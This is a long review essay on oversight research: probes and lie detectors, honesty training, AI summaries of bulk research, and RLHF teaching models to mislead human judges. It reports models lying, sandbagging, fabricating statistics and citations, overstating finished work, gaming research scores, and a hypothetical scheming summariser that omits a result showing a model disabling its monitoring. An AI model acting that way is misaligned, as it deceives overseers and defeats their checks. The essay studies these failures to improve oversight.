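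*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) collects some evidence for this view. Neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first. Strong models trained on a weaker model's answers have also avoided some of its mistakes, presumably because they already had a better idea of the task, but they copied others. Harris and colleagues expect such copying wherever a simple bad habit, such as agreeing with the user, repeatedly earns a good score. The human simulator also relies on a simple bad habit that repeatedly earns a good score.

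### Training on easy questions, testing on hard ones

There is decent evidence that models contain correct answers they don't give. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments on "quirky" language models in which linear probes recovered correct answers from the activations even when the model's output was wrong. A linear probe is about the simplest reporter possible, since it only multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

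In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe trained on easy questions still works on hard ones. They trained it on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it on other tasks. They also tested methods that use no correct answers and instead look for a true-or-false pattern in the model's responses.

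In one test, Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. When the researchers added a remark that some character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding stray punctuation to a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, on whether politicians' statements and similar claims were factually correct, all but one type of method followed a statement's political leaning more closely than its truth. The methods tended to pick up whatever was most prominent in the model, which was often somebody's opinion rather than the facts. This milder form of the vault problem appeared in ordinary models, without anyone setting up a special predictor.

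The most encouraging result came from computer commands, some of them malicious. Remarkably, the probe trained only on comparing numbers reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the larger Llama 3.1 70B. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random malicious example as more suspicious than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the 8B model, the probe reached 0.67, so a stronger model may help. But 0.87 would still be too low for the grid, because if one of the 10,000 steps were harmful, about 1,300 harmless ones would, on average, look more suspicious.

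Canavan and colleagues also mixed the maths problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. Every method gave about the same confidence on both. An overseer who got a firm answer from such a reporter couldn't tell whether the underlying model had one.

Lie detection allows a similar test, since a detector also has to distinguish what a model says from what it believes. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from models under various kinds of pressure. Some models flattered users, some pretended to be bad at chess, and some denied facts they had stated correctly a moment earlier. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, using half of the types of lie, then tested them on the other half. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95.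 On new types it was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability worked on another, so it had apparently learned what those conversations look like.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of these models may have had no hidden knowledge to report. In one set-up, a star marked the answers that the model had learned to treat as correct. The model would choose a starred wrong answer, then give a plausible justification that never mentioned the star. The process that wrote the justification may have had no access to the star's influence. A reporter can't be trained to pass on a reason that the model can't access. The engineers would face this difficulty if they asked why the planner put the eastern substation first.

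### Training for honesty in general

Developers could also teach a model to be honest on unrelated subjects and hope that it becomes honest on other subjects too. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tried this in five settings where models say things they appear to know are false, without using correct answers from those settings. In one setting, which closely resembles the vault, they taught Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny having any. An overseer who can't read the cipher can't tell whether the denial is true, but the model can evidently read it, because it obeys the instructions.

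The best training used examples of honest replies to requests that encouraged deception. It raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and prompting the models to be honest raised it further, to 65%. About a third of the answers were still dishonest, but the gain is hard to explain unless the models already had the knowledge. When models judged whether their own earlier statements were true, AUROC was 0.82 before the honesty training and 0.88 after it. Probes on the models' activations did worse than asking the models directly.

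*Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports a similar spread of honesty. Models that learned to admit simple mistakes also became more likely to confess in very different situations. The method works only if a model can put its objective into words, and according to the paper, objectives that arise by accident in training may behave differently.

Harris and colleagues tried to address the misleading score itself. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. The model scored 1 point for telling the user that a wrong answer was wrong, and between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing with it, depending on how easily the imaginary evaluator was fooled. A label in each prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, the researchers set the label to zero, a value the model had never seen, hoping it would answer as if the evaluator couldn't be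 fooled.

False agreement fell from 47.9% with ordinary training to 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Those are averages over nine runs. Six worked well, but in the other three the model kept agreeing. The test was also fairly easy. In half of the training range, agreeing with a wrong answer earned less than 1 point, so the model had plenty of practice at being honest when the label was low. In the vault, people would have to label how badly each video had fooled them, which they don't know.

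### What the test models believed

All of these experiments depend on knowing what a model believes, which is hard to establish. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may just produce the words. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that many models that other researchers had trained to lie didn't verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. This makes both good and bad results from such models hard to interpret. Cooney and colleagues built 13 new models trained to lie and used their reasoning traces to check their hidden beliefs.

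Detectors could do much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. Detection improved with model size when the lies were prompted, but *Did you lie?* leaves open whether it would also improve for lies that come from training. The paper also didn't test models trained to evade the detectors. A scheming planner might try to evade them, and Canavan and colleagues left out such planners too.

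The engineers could test a reporter on the grid by planting dangers in practice plans and counting how many it mentioned. But they could plant only dangers they understood, so the test, like the vault's training data, would cover only easy cases. Canavan and colleagues warn that when nobody has the correct answers, a method may fail without anyone noticing until the damage is done.

### ARC's change of approach

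In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that a year's work would bring either significant progress or a clear idea of why the problem was hard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since dropped most of the approaches in their paper, according to its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. Other researchers have trained models to put activations into words, as in *Activation Oracles* (2025). *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that these models can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

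The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) next idea did not use a reporter. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes examining how the predictor arrives at its forecast about the diamond. Normally, it predicts a picture of a diamond because a diamond will be there. If it predicts the same picture for some other reason, people should be suspicious, even if no one can put that reason into words. The approach requires a mathematical account of what it means for a network to produce an output for one reason rather than another, which ARC is still trying to develop. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director calls that work "an ambitious bet".

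## AI summaries of large bodies of AI research

Nobody has yet trained a reporter that reliably passes on what another model knows, so people who want to follow AI systems' work mostly depend on summaries in ordinary words. Suppose a company's AI agents spend a few months studying whether its next model will be safe, and produce 10,000 results, including experiments, measurements and notes on failed ideas. One person reading a result an hour would need about five years of full-time work to read them all. The company has to decide within weeks whether to deploy the new model, so a summariser condenses the results into a report that the staff can read in an afternoon.

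AI agents already do research quickly enough to make this a practical problem. Anthropic set nine of them to find better ways for a weak model to train a strong one. It scored methods by how much they closed the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning known methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. They also found ways to cheat on the score that the researchers hadn't foreseen. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger trial, in which agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. Lermen argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automated research will produce too much information, too quickly, for people to oversee.

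### Summaries of summaries

For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, to summarise passages of a novel, then batches of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote some of the summaries that the model learned from, and judged which of its own attempts were better. They could do this without having read the book, because at each stage they only had to compare a short text with its summary.

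The finished summaries were as good as human ones for about 5% of books. Others often read like lists of events. A reader who doubts a sentence can trace it back through the stages to the passage it came from, which would be valuable with 10,000 results. But the model has to choose what matters one passage at a time. A novelist may mention a broken lock in chapter 2 and explain its importance only in chapter 30, by which time the lock has dropped out of the summaries. Similarly, an agent might note that one of the company's tests ran with part of the log switched off, which looks trivial to anyone who doesn't know that 400 other results depend on that test.

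### Forty-eight invented languages

In 2026, researchers tested how much a weaker reader can do with a summary. They wanted a small version of the 10,000-result problem with known answers, so they invented 48 languages. They took the rules from a survey of real languages and gave each invented language a basic grammar and some exceptions that come up less often.

Three of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, from strongest to weakest) received a glossary and 100 translated phrases in each language. They had to work out the grammar and summarise it within a limit set in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read. A 150-token summary is roughly 100 words of English. A much weaker model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, then used the glossary and the summary to translate 40 new phrases into English. The summariser represents an AI that has read all the research,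 and Gemma represents the company's staff.

In one of the languages, *donufibativebsino serogorisino lukegu fa* means "pots do not chase frogs". The table shows the five rules of this language alongside two summaries, each limited to 150 tokens.

| | True rule | Opus 4.8's summary | Sonnet 4.6's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | Object, subject, verb | Object, subject, verb | Object, verb, subject |
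| Ending *-sino* | Plural | Plural | Plural |
| Prefix *donu-* | The object is an animal | The object is an animal | The object is singular |
| *fa* at the end | Makes the sentence negative | Negative, after a verb ending in a vowel | Negative, when the subject is a living creature |
| *dani* at the end | Replaces *fa* after a verb ending in a consonant | Negative, after a verb ending in a consonant | Negative, when the subject is an object |

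Sonnet got only the plural fully right, but its summary is written as neatly and confidently as Opus's. Anyone with the phrase about pots and frogs could refute it in a minute. The verb *lukegu* comes after both nouns, the word for frogs is plural although it begins with *donu-*, and the phrase ends in *fa* although pots aren't alive. One example is enough because Sonnet's rules are general claims, which a single exception disproves. A missing rule is harder to notice because only phrases that use it would reveal the gap, and a rare exception may appear in very few of the 100 phrases.

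### What the weaker models did with the summaries

Gemma translated 43% of the new phrases correctly with Opus's 150-token summary and 40% with all 100 worked examples instead. The difference is within the margin of error, so the summary could replace the examples. Gemma translated 50% correctly with both, and adding the summary to the examples helped in 39 of the 48 languages. The company's staff might likewise get more from a summary if they also read some of the original results.

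Gemma gained only about as much from Sonnet's best summary as from 15 worked examples, and less from Haiku's than from ten. Yet Sonnet itself translated 93% of phrases correctly when given the 100 examples, against 99% for Opus. Sonnet could presumably follow many patterns that it couldn't describe correctly. A company therefore can't assume that its best research agent will also explain research well. Even Opus passed on only part of its ability, since Gemma still mistranslated more than half of the phrases that Opus translated easily.

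As Opus's summaries grew beyond 150 tokens, Gemma's translations eventually got worse, by about 7 percentage points. Gemma also did worse with the full rulebook that the researchers had used to build the languages than with Opus's short version. To test whether this was because Opus had left out rare rules that confused Gemma, the researchers cut the rulebook down to the rules Opus had stated. Gemma still did better with Opus's summary, so the summary's advantage came from clearer wording.

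Checking a translation is closer to an overseer's job than producing one. The researchers gave the weaker models correct translations and wrong ones to judge, with each wrong one breaking one grammar rule. With a summary, Gemma judged up to 77% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This was better than it did with the 100 examples, and extra length no longer hurt. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, an even weaker model, couldn't use any of the summaries to translate, but it judged 64% of translations correctly with Opus's summary, compared with 51% with the glossary alone.

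This is good evidence that checking an answer is easier than producing one, at least where every answer is clearly right or wrong. But it also suggests that a summary can support only limited checking, since Gemma still got almost one judgement in four wrong in a small language with a handful of rules.

### Conflicting evidence and rare findings

Some of the company's 10,000 results will be wrong. To imitate this, the researchers put some of the invented phrases in the wrong word order and left the English translations unchanged. When the examples conflicted, Opus often stopped stating a definite order. Sonnet kept stating one even when half of the examples were wrong. In the language of pots and frogs, Sonnet gave the same wrong order as before and added that the order was flexible. Opus wrote that subject, object and verb could come in any order, and advised the reader to find the object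 by its *donu-* prefix, which works only when the object is an animal.

Opus's caution is better than a confident mistake, but it left useful evidence unused. The researchers had picked the wrong orders at random from five, so about 50 of the 100 phrases followed the true order and only about ten followed each of the others. A better summary would have given the most common order and warned that half the phrases broke it. The company's staff would need to know about such a conflict, and a summariser that left out disputed points would hide it.

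The corrupted phrases disagreed with one another, which made the true order easy to pick out. Researchers share methods and assumptions, so their mistakes often favour the same wrong conclusion, and the experiment didn't cover that case. The experiment also assumed that the summariser wasn't scheming. A scheming summariser could write a summary that made Gemma an excellent translator but left out the one exception it wanted to hide.

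The researchers also did not measure the loss of rare but decisive findings. The test phrases used each rule as often as the worked examples had, so leaving out a rule that affects 1 phrase in 100 could lower Gemma's score by about one percentage point at most. In safety research, though, one result can outweigh all the others. If 9,999 results are reassuring and one shows the new model switching off its monitoring software, the company should stop and investigate.

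### What summaries of real documents leave out

Researchers have measured omissions most carefully in medicine, where hospitals already use AI to summarise patients' records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch et al., 2026) cites a review in which clinicians checked 147 AI summaries and found 46 omissions but only 5 invented statements. It also cites a review of summaries that GPT-4 wrote for an emergency department, in which 47% left something out and 42% contained something invented. The gap between omission and invention is much smaller in the second review, so it probably depends on the model and the kind of record.

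To find omissions automatically, a program needs a way to identify what matters. Lin and colleagues trained theirs on 5,000 hospital stays for which clinicians had written their own summaries, to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician would have used. For a new patient, it picks the 100 sentences most likely to matter, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers each one. The program then lists any that are missing.

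Two doctors reviewed the top ten sentences on this list for each of 25 summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten as clinically important omissions, and both confirmed 2.8. They agreed on at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. These numbers may be too high, because the researchers didn't mix in harmless sentences to test how readily the doctors would call something an omission. They may also be too low, because nobody searched the full records for omissions the program had missed.

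The company could not easily copy this method. Clinicians have summarised hospital stays for decades, and those summaries record what they thought important. No comparable archive exists for research on whether a new kind of AI is scheming. Even a good archive would mainly teach a program what usually matters, but the staff most need to hear about a danger nobody has reported before.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tried a method that needs no archive. They change one fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", and leave the summary unchanged. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's wording is given each version of the source. Changing the fact should lower that probability if the summary covers the fact, and make little difference if it doesn't.

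They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, with a particular fact in only one summary of each pair. The method scored an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.64. But part of the signal came from wording. A simpler form of the method, which changes each fact only once, scored 0.71 to 0.78, and this fell to about 0.6 after the researchers corrected for how the model reacted to harmless paraphrases. The method also can't look for a fact until someone names it.

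A summariser given many sources may omit one entirely. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts found that AI answers meant to draw on several papers sometimes ignored whole papers.

### Claims that grow broader

A summary can also include a finding but leave out its limits. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarised. It counted a summary's conclusion as broader than the original if the summary turned a result about some people into a claim about people in general, changed the past tense to the present, or turned the result into a recommendation. Three of the ten models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) did this in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Claude models did this least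 often.

Expert writers had summarised some of the same medical articles for a journal, and the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries as in theirs. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely. Minimising the randomness in the models' word choice made such conclusions much less likely.

Some of these changes are harmless, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But such changes could mislead the company's staff. For example, if an agent reports that "in 38 of 40 tests, the model admitted its mistakes when asked", a summariser might shorten this to "the model admits its mistakes", leaving out the two failures and the fact that the model had been asked.

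Two other papers suggest where the extra breadth comes from. *Generics in science communication* (2026) says that models may read unqualified claims, such as "parental warmth is protective", more broadly than the scientists meant them. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model took a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. A summariser that read 10,000 abstracts instead of the full papers to save time would start from the more confident versions of the results.

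Newer models write more smoothly, but their summaries still fall short of human ones in content. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people compare human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summary ranked higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the kind of document. People rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to the source, but found those by GPT and Claude more coherent. Of these qualities, overseers can judge only coherence without opening the sources, so a coherent summary could easily make them too confident that it is also informative and faithful.

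The company's summariser would also read documents that other AI models wrote. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) reports that when AI-written notes padded out patients' records, AI summaries of those records became longer, and the records supported a smaller share of the summaries' claims. Agents that write long reports could make the summariser's job harder in the same way.

### How honest agents could produce a wrong safety assessment

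Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the company could reach a confident but wrong conclusion even if the summariser avoids all of these faults. That conclusion would be an "overall safety assessment", their term for an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming, given all the evidence. They assume that none of the agents is scheming, although an agent may still cheat on a particular task or oversell its work.

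Nobody can test that directly, because the company can't put a possibly dangerous model where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does. Its agents have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and somebody has to judge how well each result applies to the real model. Anthropic has had Claude train models to do better on benchmarks for deception and similar failures, and it calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

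Experts often make the same mistakes in such judgements. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light, though they had no evidence for it. Physicists corrected this mistake because they kept doing experiments and eventually had to give up the idea, but a company that deploys a scheming model may not get the chance to correct its own.

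Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. If training rewards agents for work that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will be the ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that nobody thinks to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The volume of work puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly, and they may not be able to follow some of the arguments. Agents with the same training, including any AI reviewer, are also likely to make the same mistakes.

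Current models do oversell their work. Bowkis and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks 29% of the time. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye gave agents thousands of dollars' worth of computing to match a training method that people had recently invented. The best agent achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". Anyone can check a claim about a training method by running it and measuring the gain, but nobody can check in that way a judgement about how much an honesty test reveals about a future model.

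The trial with 936 agents gives some support to both sides. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, the agents' studies scored higher than recent human papers on rigour and on matching claims to evidence, and many agents publicly corrected their own mistakes. But when review relied only on a study's text, agents often overstated findings of no effect and missed errors in the code. Reviewers that ran the code and used the data caught flaws that text-only reviewers missed. Maier writes that the agents also kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. Links like these would let the company's staff check any number in a summary, but not a judgement about what the numbers mean.

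Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where he thinks there is "a real shot" at doing it safely. But he lists evaluation among the main obstacles, especially for research that people can neither test by experiment nor check with formal methods. His disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues seems to be more about the odds of success than about where the difficulty lies.

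### Ten papers that share one assumption

Even if each result is correct, the staff still have to combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI models come to behave as they do, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

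Suppose, for illustration, that the staff initially think there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and that each paper reports a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. A scheming model would pass ten independent tests about once in 1,000 tries, so ten passes would lower the chance that the model is scheming to about 0.1%.

Now say there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in that case a scheming model passes every test. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is

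0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the chance that the model is scheming comes to 0.101 / (1 + 0.101), or about 9%. That is roughly 90 times the first answer, from exactly the same ten results. Another 9,990 passes of the same kind would hardly change it, because nearly all of the remaining doubt is about the theory. One good test of the theory would be worth more than all of them.

The summary "ten out of ten tests passed" is true but leads to the wrong answer. The staff also need to know that all ten tests depend on the theory. This may not be written in any of the papers, because researchers often don't state assumptions they all share. Bowkis and colleagues add that links between results can be complicated and can change suddenly. For example, if the new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at the same time. They suggest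 borrowing methods from engineers who write safety cases, some of whom map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They doubt that existing methods of scalable oversight, including debate between AI models, can combine evidence of this kind.

The company might instead ask an agent to choose the ten most important papers out of the 10,000, and have staff read those carefully. Ten papers are few enough to compare for shared assumptions. But the staff would then be trusting the agent's judgement of importance, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, and they would learn little about the other 9,990. They could also read some papers chosen at random, but they would probably miss a single alarming one.

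### Scoring a summary by what it lets a reader predict

Bowkis and colleagues propose compactification, a way of judging a condensed body of research without asking whether people find it convincing. An agent would periodically produce a few new pieces of research to capture what it had learned from the whole collection. A separate AI model would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original results. More accurate predictions would give the new research a higher score, which developers could use in training.

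The score has an advantage over human approval because a computer can compare each prediction with the results the agents already reported. Fluent wording raises the score only if it helps the reader predict those results. The test with invented languages was a simple version of this. Gemma's translations were the predictions, and the score showed that the grammar Sonnet had confidently written was wrong. People would also have only a few studies to examine, so they could check each one more carefully and look for shared assumptions.

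Opus's summaries helped Gemma translate but did not help Qwen, so a summary that scores well with one reader may be of little use to another. Developers who train a summariser to help an AI reader would have to test separately whether it also helps people.

A summary can still score well if it omits a rare but important finding. If it leaves out the one result in 10,000 in which the new model switched off its monitoring, a reader could still predict the other 9,999 correctly and score 99.99%. The developers could give such results a thousand times more weight, but only for dangers they had already thought of.

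The score also measures agreement with the original results, even if those results are a poor guide to the new model. In the example of the ten papers, an accurate summary would let a reader predict that the model passed every test, so it would score perfectly even if the shared theory were wrong. The company could make the scoring more demanding by asking the reader to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet, preferably ones that don't depend on the theory, and then running them. That would cost more, and it would cover only behaviour that can be tested safely before deployment.

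## Explanations trained to win approval and explanations trained to be checked

A computer can score a summary by how well it helps a reader predict results, but only if somebody has the actual results to compare the predictions with. For much other work, developers rely on people's opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. The ratings measure whether an answer looks good to the rater, so a false answer can score well.

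### How approval can favour a wrong answer

Suppose the grid engineers train their summariser by giving it 1 point for every answer they accept. They ask whether any hospital will lose its backup supply. The correct answer is that one probably will, for a night, but the summariser hedges when it says this and gives reasons that are hard to follow. The engineers accept answers like this 55% of the time. They accept a wrong answer, a firm no that cites a generator test nobody carried out, 85% of the time. The wrong answer therefore earns more on average, 0.85 points compared with 0.55. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so the summariser becomes more likely to give the wrong answer, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

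The engineers could add a penalty for every falsehood they catch. If they catch the false answer 15% of the time, the penalty has to be more than 2 points for the honest answer to score higher on average. At exactly 2 points, the false answer averages 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55, the same as the honest one. If the summariser improves until they catch only 5%, the penalty has to be more than 8 points. They can't calculate the right penalty without knowing how many falsehoods they have missed. Armstrong's objection to judging summaries by readers' reactions therefore doesn't depend on superintelligence.

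### Judges with three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real people. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though most people would need about fifteen minutes just to read the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases.

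The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them in training. For the reading task, they used two automatic scores, one modelled on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they noticed that people mostly try a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest. Training barely changed how often the models were right but greatly changed the judges' decisions.

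| Task and training score | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first of these scores, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The judges, who were students, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the increase wasn't due to a lack of effort.

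Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent and supported the wrong answers with invented statistics or selectively chosen passages from the text. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models' mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed score caused the problem, rather than training in general.

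The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the judges might have done better with more time. But an engineer given a four-page summary of a 10,000-step plan has even less chance of reading the original than a judge had in three minutes.

### Later experiments on rewarding persuasion

For *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained small models as shopping assistants. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customer, played by a larger AI model, could not. As the assistant was trained on the customer's immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what such an assistant claimed about the cheapest product. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the assistant said it had the feature 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after. When the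 product information didn't mention the feature, the assistant claimed it was there 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% after. Multiple-choice questions suggested that the model could still tell which claims were true, although it had mostly stopped reporting this to the customer.

*RLHS* addressed this by delaying the customer's rating of the assistant until a simulation had shown how the purchase would turn out. Real value then rose along with satisfaction. The engineers could similarly run a plan through a grid simulator before rating the summary. The simulator might be wrong, but the summariser couldn't change its results by rewording the summary. This would only cover consequences that the simulator models, and much of the risk in a new kind of plan may come from those it leaves out.

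Competition for an audience can have the same effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, and sales rose 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose 14.0%. The models were deceptive even when instructed to stay truthful.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In each game, one AI model played the prosecutor and another the juror, and the prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's belief changed. Against a sceptical juror, the prosecutor invented about one claim per game before training and more than six after it. By the end of training, nearly every game against this juror contained false information, compared with 73% of games against a neutral one. If training rewards only persuasion,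 an overseer who is hard to convince may therefore get more fabrication.

Some of these inventions were probably mistakes, because the trained models also became worse at recognising their own unsupported claims. The best remedy combined guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for misconduct. Wei and colleagues could apply that penalty because each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, and another model checked the prosecutor's claims against it.

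Ordinary released models show a similar pattern, though its cause is less certain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared openly available models at different stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% in models trained only to predict text and 56.7% after the further training that turns them into assistants. The assistant models invented far more when asked for sources. A simple scoring model based only on surface features of the citations rated the assistant models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. But Naboulsi points out that the models may simply have been following the instruction to cite something, and only an experiment that varies the reward during training could settle the question.

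### Which kinds of help make people better judges

An explanation can mislead people even if nobody trained the AI to persuade. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI. Sophie Bridgers, a researcher there, explains in the talk *Scalable Oversight* that average accuracy can hide this problem, because the AI's help may raise the average while making people less accurate than they would be alone whenever the AI is wrong.

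In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for a way for AI to help human raters that avoids this trade-off. The raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker could search the web, quote evidence, reason about each claim, and give a verdict and a confidence level. It was right more often than the raters overall, but less often on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. The researchers showed different parts of its output to different groups of raters and compared the groups' accuracy on those 280 sentences.

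Showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that made them significantly more accurate overall. When the AI's own verdict was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was not clearly different (64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were about 85% accurate when the AI was right but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

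Accuracy was 91.3% when the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and people with evidence decided the rest, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But once the raters had more practice, they did just as well without the evidence, and seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone.

This suggests asking the summariser for quoted steps with their numbers before asking whether the plan is safe, so that the engineers can form their own view. But they would still depend on the summariser to choose the steps, and the trained models in Wen and colleagues' reading task fooled people partly through their choice of quotations. The DeepMind result comes from a fact-checker whose developers hadn't rewarded it for winning raters' approval.

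Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found the same danger in a wider set of tasks, with 416 raters. One assistant offered three possible answers with reasons, and another split each task into parts and filled in most of them. Overall accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. But on questions that the AI got wrong, raters were right just over 36% of the time without help and 21% or 22% with it. When judging plans made by AI agents, unaided raters recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, and those with help recognised 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the assistant. These comparisons between groups were not a controlled trial, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

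Explanations sometimes help people judge an AI's advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI. They recovered from 27.5% of the AI's mistakes when they saw only its answer, and from 47.5% when they also saw an AI-written explanation. With the explanation, they also agreed with its correct answers more often. The explanations may have helped because an LSAT question contains nearly everything a reader needs to test an argument. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a smaller benefit. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but didn't significantly change how often they overrode wrong advice.

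An explanation is less useful when the reader can't test it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates difficult maths and science exam problems, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong. With no explanation, people accepted 61% of the right answers and about 53% of the wrong ones. An explanation arguing for the answer raised these figures to 75% and about 58%. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, people accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones, which was the widest gap. Each group had only 25 people, so the differences for wrong answers could be due to chance.

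People may also judge explanations by the wrong features. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that people playing a question-answering game with AI partners tended to choose explanations with quotations and overlapping words.

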